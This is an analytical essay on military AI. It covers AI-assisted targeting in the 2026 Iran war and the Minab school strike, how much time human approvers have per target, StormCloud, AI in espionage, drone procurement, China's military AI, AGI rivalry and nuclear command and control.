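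Fighting in the Iran war was still going on almost nine months after it began, so the war has not yet supported one possible argument for the new systems, that a faster campaign saves lives by ending a war sooner.

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that when people and machines work together at different speeds, the technology may start to drive human decisions, even with tight safeguards. Human Rights Watch made a legal criticism in March, arguing that the reported use of old intelligence in the school strike showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Both criticisms can be true even if strikes have become more precise on average.

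### The Minab school

On February 28th 2026, the first day of the war, a missile, probably an American Tomahawk, hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Joshi's article put the death toll at 175, but later counts are lower. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) report at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. A UN mission also counted 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

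The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images from 2013 show them together, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* reports that an American intelligence database still listed the building as military. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and left a note, but the people preparing the strike missed it, partly because their computer systems did not share information.

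Joshi had suggested in March that the cause might be a failure to recheck an old target, and these reports largely support him. He had heard of the same problem in Gaza from an Israeli analyst, who said that when strikes killed civilians, it was often because Hamas had stopped using the building and families had moved in. The Israeli army did recheck its targets, but not often enough. A larger target bank makes rechecking harder, because every entry can go out of date.

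The extent of AI's contribution is less clear. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists. *Kill Chain* replies that Maven processed the list and that the argument over Claude distracted people from this. By November, media reports citing American officials had blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

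These explanations are compatible, since people may have entered the wrong information and software may have helped turn it into a strike before anybody checked. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up that type of error.

The Pentagon could say more about the strike on the school. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the armed forces had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first report in April and that CENTCOM has held on to it since, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had not published any findings by late November.

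CENTCOM has reportedly tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software might well catch a case like Minab by comparing new satellite images with old database entries. Staff would still have to act on the warning, and an official told Joshi that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had cut the number of people working on civilian protection by 90% and that CENTCOM's own civilian-protection team was at a third of its former size.

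### How much time an approver has

In both the American and Israeli forces, a person approves each target except in emergencies such as air defence against a large salvo. How much this protects civilians depends partly on how long that person has to review each target. One person approving 400 targets a day without a break would have 216 seconds for each. The table repeats this calculation for other rates in Joshi's essay and CSIS's account, and shows how many eight-hour shifts an armed force would need to give every target ten minutes.

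| Targets a day | What the rate describes | Seconds each, one approver | Shifts needed for ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | American campaign in Iran | 216 | 9 |
| 1,000 | First 24 hours of the war | 86 | 21 |
| 1,500 | Goal of an American unit in Europe | 58 | 32 |
| 5,000 | Estimate for Maven with language models | 17 | 105 |

These numbers do not measure how long anyone spent on a target in Iran, because several officers can approve targets at once and a unit that develops 1,500 targets does not have to strike them all. But there is still a staffing problem. A colleague of Brigadier General Steve Carpenter, who set the goal of 1,500, admitted that it was beyond "human scope". The lowest figure in the table is close to the 20 seconds that +972's sources described.

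A force can also review targets months before a war, when staff have more time for the first check. But the information may then be out of date by the time of the strike, as it was at Minab. Reviewing a target just before the strike avoids that problem but forces staff to hurry. A sensible system would do both, which requires more reviewers as the target bank grows.

Steve Feldstein, the Carnegie specialist, told O'Connor that the time to review targets was already "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. Amodei said in June that the Minab strike had not broken Anthropic's rules because a person made the final decision. The Next Web pointed out that he could not know this if he did not know how the armed forces had used Claude. His rule requires a person to decide but does not specify how much time or information that person needs.

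### More targets and no strategy

Joshi's main criticism of the bombing of Iran is that America used a system built for shock to fight a war of attrition. Commanders usually value fast targeting because it lets them hit so many headquarters and other key points at once that the enemy cannot react. Joshi told ChinaTalk that America kept finding more things to hit after that shock had worn off. CENTCOM kept announcing totals, "as if the jump from 3,000 to 6,000 is twice the winning". He agreed with James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, who compared the totals to American body counts in Vietnam. They measured effort, not whether ships could use the Strait of Hormuz or whether the regime was losing control.

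By the time of Joshi's May essay, America had hit 13,000 targets and Israel thousands more, but American intelligence indicated that 75% of Iran's launchers and 70% of its missiles had survived. Iran could still make long-range drones, and its remaining weapons threatened shipping in the strait. Despite tactical transparency, Iran, a large and mountainous country, had hidden its launchers for months. Joshi doubted that hitting 4,000 targets a day would have been ten times as effective as hitting 400, because a military cannot work out from the number of targets, however large, how destroying them would defeat the enemy.

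The campaign arguably achieved more than those percentages suggest. In March Joshi gave "clear credit" for the suppression of Iran's missiles. Iran was launching far fewer because its crews had enormous trouble bringing launchers out without being hit. A launcher stuck in a tunnel counts as surviving but does little damage. In 1991 America and its allies flew more than 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud missiles, and there is no evidence that they destroyed any. Joshi calls the removal of 30% of Iran's missiles impressive by comparison.

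He also accepts that faster targeting can sometimes matter a great deal. Ukraine moved many of its air defences just before Russia invaded in 2022, so Russia's first strikes hit empty positions. He writes that the war might have gone differently if Russia had updated its targets more quickly.

Defenders of Maven could add that the software was not designed to choose the war's aims. Joshi would probably agree, since he called the campaign "operational excellence" and blamed its failings on strategy. He had heard an argument that America should weaken Iran before a possible war in the Pacific, to avoid fighting both at once. On that view, even partial destruction is useful. Joshi was very sceptical of this argument, because the war was using up American strength and had revealed Iranian capabilities that might deter future attacks.

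Later events favour Joshi's side of the argument. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, reportedly told the White House that his list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, much as Israel's generals had complained in 2006. In August the strategist Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judged that strategic air power had failed again, even with help from AI. Suppressing the launchers had reduced Iran's missile fire in the spring, but in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers dared to use the strait.

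## AI in headquarters, intelligence agencies and the rivalry with China

American forces could strike Iran so quickly because they had spent years connecting their sensors, software and weapons. Britain's Royal Navy had tried something similar on a much smaller scale in late 2021.

### StormCloud and the AI-assisted staff

The navy asked Microsoft and Amazon Web Services how a hypothetical commando team in the Caribbean might coordinate better with the missiles on a frigate. The two companies brought in BAE Systems, Anduril and other arms-makers, and within 12 weeks they demonstrated a system called StormCloud in Somerset. According to *Model major-general* (2024), a briefing on AI and war in The Economist, radios linked marines, drones and other sensors in a mesh network, so that each could see what the others saw. Small, rugged computers strapped to the commandos' vehicles with bungee cables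 processed some of the data on the spot, and satellites carried the rest to distant cloud servers. The software directed the drones to watch a chosen area, picked out objects below them and proposed a weapon for each target.

An officer involved said StormCloud was "miles ahead" of human officers in a conventional headquarters for speed and reliability. The briefing gives no measurements to support this, and the demonstration in Somerset took place under easier conditions than those of a war.

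According to the briefing's subtitle, an AI-assisted general staff "may be more important than killer robots". Much of the reasoning comes from two retired generals, the American Clint Hinote and the Australian Mick Ryan. They think drones alone disrupt war without transforming it. The larger change comes when digital command systems and networks of civilian and military sensors give front-line soldiers information that once stayed in a distant headquarters. Such software also makes it harder to separate understanding a battlefield from acting on it. GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program that collects data on Russian targets for the artillery, can already list them in the order a commander prefers.

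The briefing is unsigned, so the judgement about killer robots is the newspaper's. Joshi expressed a similar view in his own name eight months later, when he told ChinaTalk that decision support was the place to look for transformation.

Arthur Holland Michel, who has written on the subject for the International Committee of the Red Cross, expects such software to move on to vaguer tasks, such as predicting what an enemy intends to do. That would make human approval less reliable, because an officer can look at a photograph and see whether the software has found a tank but has no similar way to check a prediction about a general's intentions.

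StormCloud moved slowly after the trial. By 2024 its second version had £10m in funding, but internal politics and the rules for approving new technology were holding it up. The officer said that if Britain were seriously worried about war, it would have spent more than £100m and put the system into service within months. In May 2026 British targeting still used more than 270 applications on 20 computer systems, according to Joshi's farewell essay for The Economist. Some were so incompatible that a person had to roll a swivel chair from one terminal to another. The head of the British army told Joshi that the time from sensor to shooter had fallen by 33%, though it is hard to know how good that is without a starting figure. America has gone much further. All its combatant commands now have Maven, according to a speaker at a Carnegie Endowment discussion.

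A better-connected headquarters can still be an easy target. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia, recently watched a well-equipped American brigade train in the Mojave Desert and told Joshi that its command posts were dangerously exposed.

### What AI does for spies and to them

RUSI credits Joshi with a special report on espionage. This is almost certainly the series on spycraft that The Economist published in July 2024, since he also appeared that month on a podcast about the same subject, The Economist's *SpookGPT* (2024). The podcast is about how technology gives spies far more data but makes it harder for them to stay undercover. One chapter of the series, The Economist's *Private firms and open sources are giving spies a run for their money* (2024), adds that governments now have commercial rivals, with which they often cooperate.

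According to the chapter on signals intelligence, part of which a forum user called Caute_Cautim reposted, American interception produced most of the intelligence that revealed Russia's invasion plans in 2021. It also describes how most internet traffic is now encrypted and much of the data worth stealing is stored in the cloud. The same networks run cars, power grids and weapons, so a hacker who breaks in to spy may also be able to sabotage them.

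AI mostly helps analysts handle large volumes of material. Tamir Hayman, who led Israeli military intelligence until 2021, told The Economist that the two big breakthroughs had been speech-to-text software and computer vision. The first let analysts search intercepted calls for keywords, and the second did something similar for pictures. Britain's Project Spotter uses neural networks to monitor places around the clock for changes in satellite images. In 2024 these tools still had trouble with difficult cases such as partly hidden weapons.

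Finding a few dangerous people in a large population is harder. *Machine intelligence*, an older article on AI in spy agencies, reports that GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, promised to be open about its algorithms' margins of error. A small margin can matter a lot when an agency's targets are rare. Suppose 100 foreign agents live among 10m people, and a program flags 99% of the agents and 1% of everybody else. It will flag 99 agents and about 100,000 innocent people, whom somebody then has to rule out.

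The same techniques work against an agency's own officers. According to CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a hostile service with one photograph of a suspected case officer (a spy who recruits and runs informants) could use AI to search ten years of images for everywhere that officer has been and everyone they met. Biometric passports make it hard to travel under a second name, and a false identity looks unconvincing without years of social media history. In his 2026 essay, Joshi reports that Israel hacked traffic cameras in Tehran to track Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, before killing him. In November 2025 he shared on Bluesky the case of a special-forces operator who received mail at home addressed to an alias he had used abroad.

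In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) nevertheless argues that AI makes human sources more valuable. If every country can afford good satellites and interception, secrets that only a person can supply give a larger advantage. AI will also produce more convincing fakes, so agencies will need informants whose reliability they have tested over years. If AI makes electronic messages less secure, spies may return to dead drops, where one person leaves a package for another to collect.

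Mulligan used to work for the CIA, so he may be inclined to see a future for its traditional work, but his first two points are persuasive. The return to dead drops is more doubtful, because hiding a package avoids the phone network but both people still have to walk past the cameras that CSIS describes. Dead drops would work best in places with little surveillance, which are becoming rarer.

Joshi seems to favour combining digital tools with traditional work with human sources. He posted a passage on Bluesky from another academic article that argues for this, saying that the tools do not replace the older work. He added no comment, so the post shows his interest more than his opinion. He was more direct with ChinaTalk about the value of allies. He accepted that America provides most of the signals intelligence in the Five Eyes, its pact with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But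 he said that losing the 25% its allies contribute would leave America paying a lot more for less, because it would lose coverage of places such as the Arctic and the South Pacific.

### Why the West can't simply copy Ukraine

In February 2025 Jordan Schneider asked Joshi on ChinaTalk why America couldn't match Ukraine's drone production, then about 1.5m a year, and Joshi gave four reasons.

Ukraine is at war and has dropped many of its rules. It can put a warhead factory next to a town, which would be very difficult in Britain or America. Its drones also contain many Chinese parts, which American law bars from the Pentagon's drones. Western governments also set stricter standards, including for cyber-security and resistance to jamming, so a Ukrainian drone that works well enough at the front might fail a Western audit. Ukraine had an excellent technology sector before the war and has in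 effect nationalised it, whereas Western governments can't order their software engineers to build weapons.

A government could relax its factory rules or its standards fairly quickly. Chinese parts are a harder problem, because a country that relied on them could lose its supply in a war with China, when it needed the most drones. Horowitz agreed with all four reasons but was more optimistic about building cheaply. He pointed to an American request for a long-range cruise missile costing $150,000-300,000, when some existing missiles cost $1m or more.

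Joshi used Helsing, a German company, to show the trade-off. In Ukraine it fits its software to airframes from several local manufacturers, which is quick and cheap but requires constant adaptation. In southern Germany it builds drones for NATO countries in its own factories. This costs more, but Helsing controls the supply chain and can design the hardware around the software. Horowitz worried about being tied to one supplier. He compared a drone's airframe to a truck and its software to a brain, and wanted governments to own enough of the design to replace the software when something better becomes available.

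### How far precise mass can go

Joshi also asked whether precise mass works equally well at every range. A jet-powered weapon that must fly hundreds of kilometres and get past air defences does not benefit from the huge consumer-electronics industry the way a small FPV drone does, so its price may fall much less.

Horowitz replied that a cheap weapon doesn't have to get past the defences by itself, because an army can fire many at once. At his prices, one $3m advanced cruise missile costs as much as 10-20 of the proposed cheap ones. If the warheads were similar, the same money would buy as many hits on average even if each cheap missile had only a tenth to a twentieth of the expensive one's chance of getting through. Firing more missiles helps little against a deep bunker, because small warheads may not damage it however many hit.

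Joshi thinks that whether cheap drones can replace expensive weapons depends on the job. He thinks cheap strike drones can replace many anti-tank missiles, because they do the same thing for much less money. But his 2026 essay noted that when India and Pakistan fought in 2025, piloted jets firing expensive long-range missiles carried out the most serious strikes, even though both sides used many drones. That fits a high-low mix of expensive and cheap weapons, although a short clash is a poor test of cheap weapons, whose main advantage is that an army can keep replacing them.

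### Letting small projects fail

Joshi blames much of the delay on how governments handle risk. He quoted Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, then head of Britain's armed forces, who had complained of "pockets of innovation" without wider change. Radakin proposed two systems. Nuclear weapons and other core projects would stay "fail-safe", while a growing share of smaller projects would be "safe to fail", meaning officials could try them quickly and drop those that didn't work.

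Horowitz described what happens without such freedom. At the Pentagon he had helped to run Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of cheap autonomous systems for a possible war in the Pacific. For its first round, the Pentagon had to give Congress more than 40 briefings to move about 0.05% of the defence budget. Moving 1% would take more than 800 at that rate, though the number of briefings would not actually rise in proportion to the request. Joshi agreed that a department could not change much this way. He wanted Congress to give officials flexible money and judge the results after six months.

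Even without such disputes, Horowitz said, an American service waits two years between deciding to invest in a technology and receiving the money. Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin, who leads Britain's Integrated Warfare Centre, told Joshi that a drone typically needs a substantial software upgrade every six weeks and new hardware every six months. A drone that was current when the service decided to invest could therefore be four hardware generations behind when the money arrived.

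Congress has reasons for caution, and Horowitz conceded that each of its spending rules exists because of something the Pentagon once did. Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief buyer under President Joe Biden, told people impressed by a prototype to ask when it would go into production, in what numbers and at what unit cost. Horowitz thought this attitude belonged to 1995. But LaPlante's questions are reasonable, and a safe-to-fail system would need somebody to ask them before a small experiment became a large order.

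The two men also differed about whether President Donald Trump's administration would do better. Horowitz saw an opportunity, because its nominees talked sensibly about innovation and Trump was in a strong position with Congress. Joshi feared that people who had disrupted the car and rocket industries would lack the patience to win over a congressman who only wanted the factory in his own state.

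In his 2026 essay, Joshi still found armed forces buying the wrong things, though he did not say whether Congress now moves money more easily. Matt Van Wagenen, an American general who had recently retired from NATO's main military command, told him the alliance was "investing in yesterday's technology" and that its planning process rested on "decades-old stuff". Van Wagenen expects future formations to be "wildly unmanned". Joshi thought that might go too far, but judged that armies without recent experience of the new warfare were much more likely to be spending too little on it than too much.

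### China's military AI

America's slow procurement matters most in a contest with China. In 2024 The Economist cited a Georgetown University study of procurement data that found the two countries were giving similar attention to similar military uses of AI. It also reported that America had produced 61 notable AI models in 2023 and China 15. That comparison is out of date, since the best Chinese models are now only some months behind the leading American ones. A count of models also does not show how many of them an army can use.

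Joshi has said less about China's armed forces than about Russia's or America's. On ChinaTalk he recommended the work of Sam Bresnick, a Georgetown researcher who studies what Chinese officers and experts write about AI. Joshi took from it that these officers and experts share many of their Western counterparts' worries, including whether they can explain a system's output, keep control of it and find enough computing power. He thought this a useful corrective to grand Chinese statements about "intelligentized" warfare. The writings don't show how well Chinese systems would work. Horowitz said that probably no army's wartime performance was harder to predict than that of China's, because it has not fought for decades.

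### Would artificial general intelligence decide the contest?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Some in Silicon Valley compare the race to build it with the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. Schneider asked his guests about this comparison, and Horowitz did most of the answering.

Horowitz doubted that AGI would arrive at one clear moment and immediately transform military power. AI might keep improving while people argued over whether it counted as AGI. Slow adoption worried him most. American companies could make the breakthroughs while the Pentagon struggled to buy them, and China could develop the technology later but put it to use sooner. The 40 briefings are some evidence for this worry.

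Schneider then asked whether one country might attack another to stop it from reaching AGI. Horowitz said that the idea relies on three assumptions, and he doubted all of them:

- AGI is a finish line, and crossing it brings a sudden jump in capability.
- Coming second is worthless, because the winner's advantage cancels out everything its rivals have, probably including their nuclear weapons.
- The attacker can see its rival's progress clearly enough to know what to hit and when.

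A government with even slight doubts would have good reason to try to catch up rather than start a war with a nuclear power. Horowitz added that attacks with no crisis already under way have been very rare in history.

Schneider accepted much of this but suggested that the rivalry could come to resemble Israel's long campaign of sabotage and assassinations against Iran's nuclear programme. Horowitz replied that AI companies already face constant hacking, that wrecking one data centre would not stop a country's research, and that killing scientists could start the very war the attacker wanted to avoid. His argument against a surprise attack is strong in peacetime but weaker in a crisis over Taiwan, when leaders might already expect to fight and an AI laboratory would be another target.

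Joshi did not comment on the strike scenario, so neither the objections nor the conclusion should count as his.

### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could still retaliate after a surprise attack. AI could weaken that belief by helping an attacker find hidden weapons. Joshi writes that submarines have "so far succumbed least to transparency". He had told ChinaTalk that radio waves barely penetrate water, which makes underwater drones hard to control. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses whether future AI could make the oceans transparent.

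Finding most of the submarines would not be enough. If an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines at sea, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one survived to fire. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* argues that nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target, so nobody can be nearly certain of success. Its guests consider cyber-attacks on command networks the most plausible danger, because even a delay in the order to retaliate could give an attacker time to hunt down the remaining weapons.

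Governments have concentrated on who gives the order to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a "dead hand" system meant to retaliate if a first strike killed the country's leaders. Russia still has it, and a former Soviet officer told The Economist of rumours that it now uses AI. The retired American general Shanahan (2025) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch. But states have not agreed on what human control means, according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), a report from SIPRI, a Stockholm peace-research institute.

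Joshi has said very little about AI and nuclear weapons together. The nuclear passages of his 2026 essay do not mention AI, and his Bluesky posts on the subject in late 2025 mostly quote other people. But the essay describes a danger that faster targeting could make worse. If China invaded Taiwan and America intervened, American forces would try to paralyse China's decision-making by targeting the links between its units instead of attacking ships and aircraft one by one. Franz-Stefan Gady, an Austrian military analyst, warned Joshi that China uses many of the same systems to control its nuclear forces. Its leaders might mistake a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. The Biden-Xi agreement would not prevent this, because human leaders would still decide whether to launch, while losing contact with their own forces.
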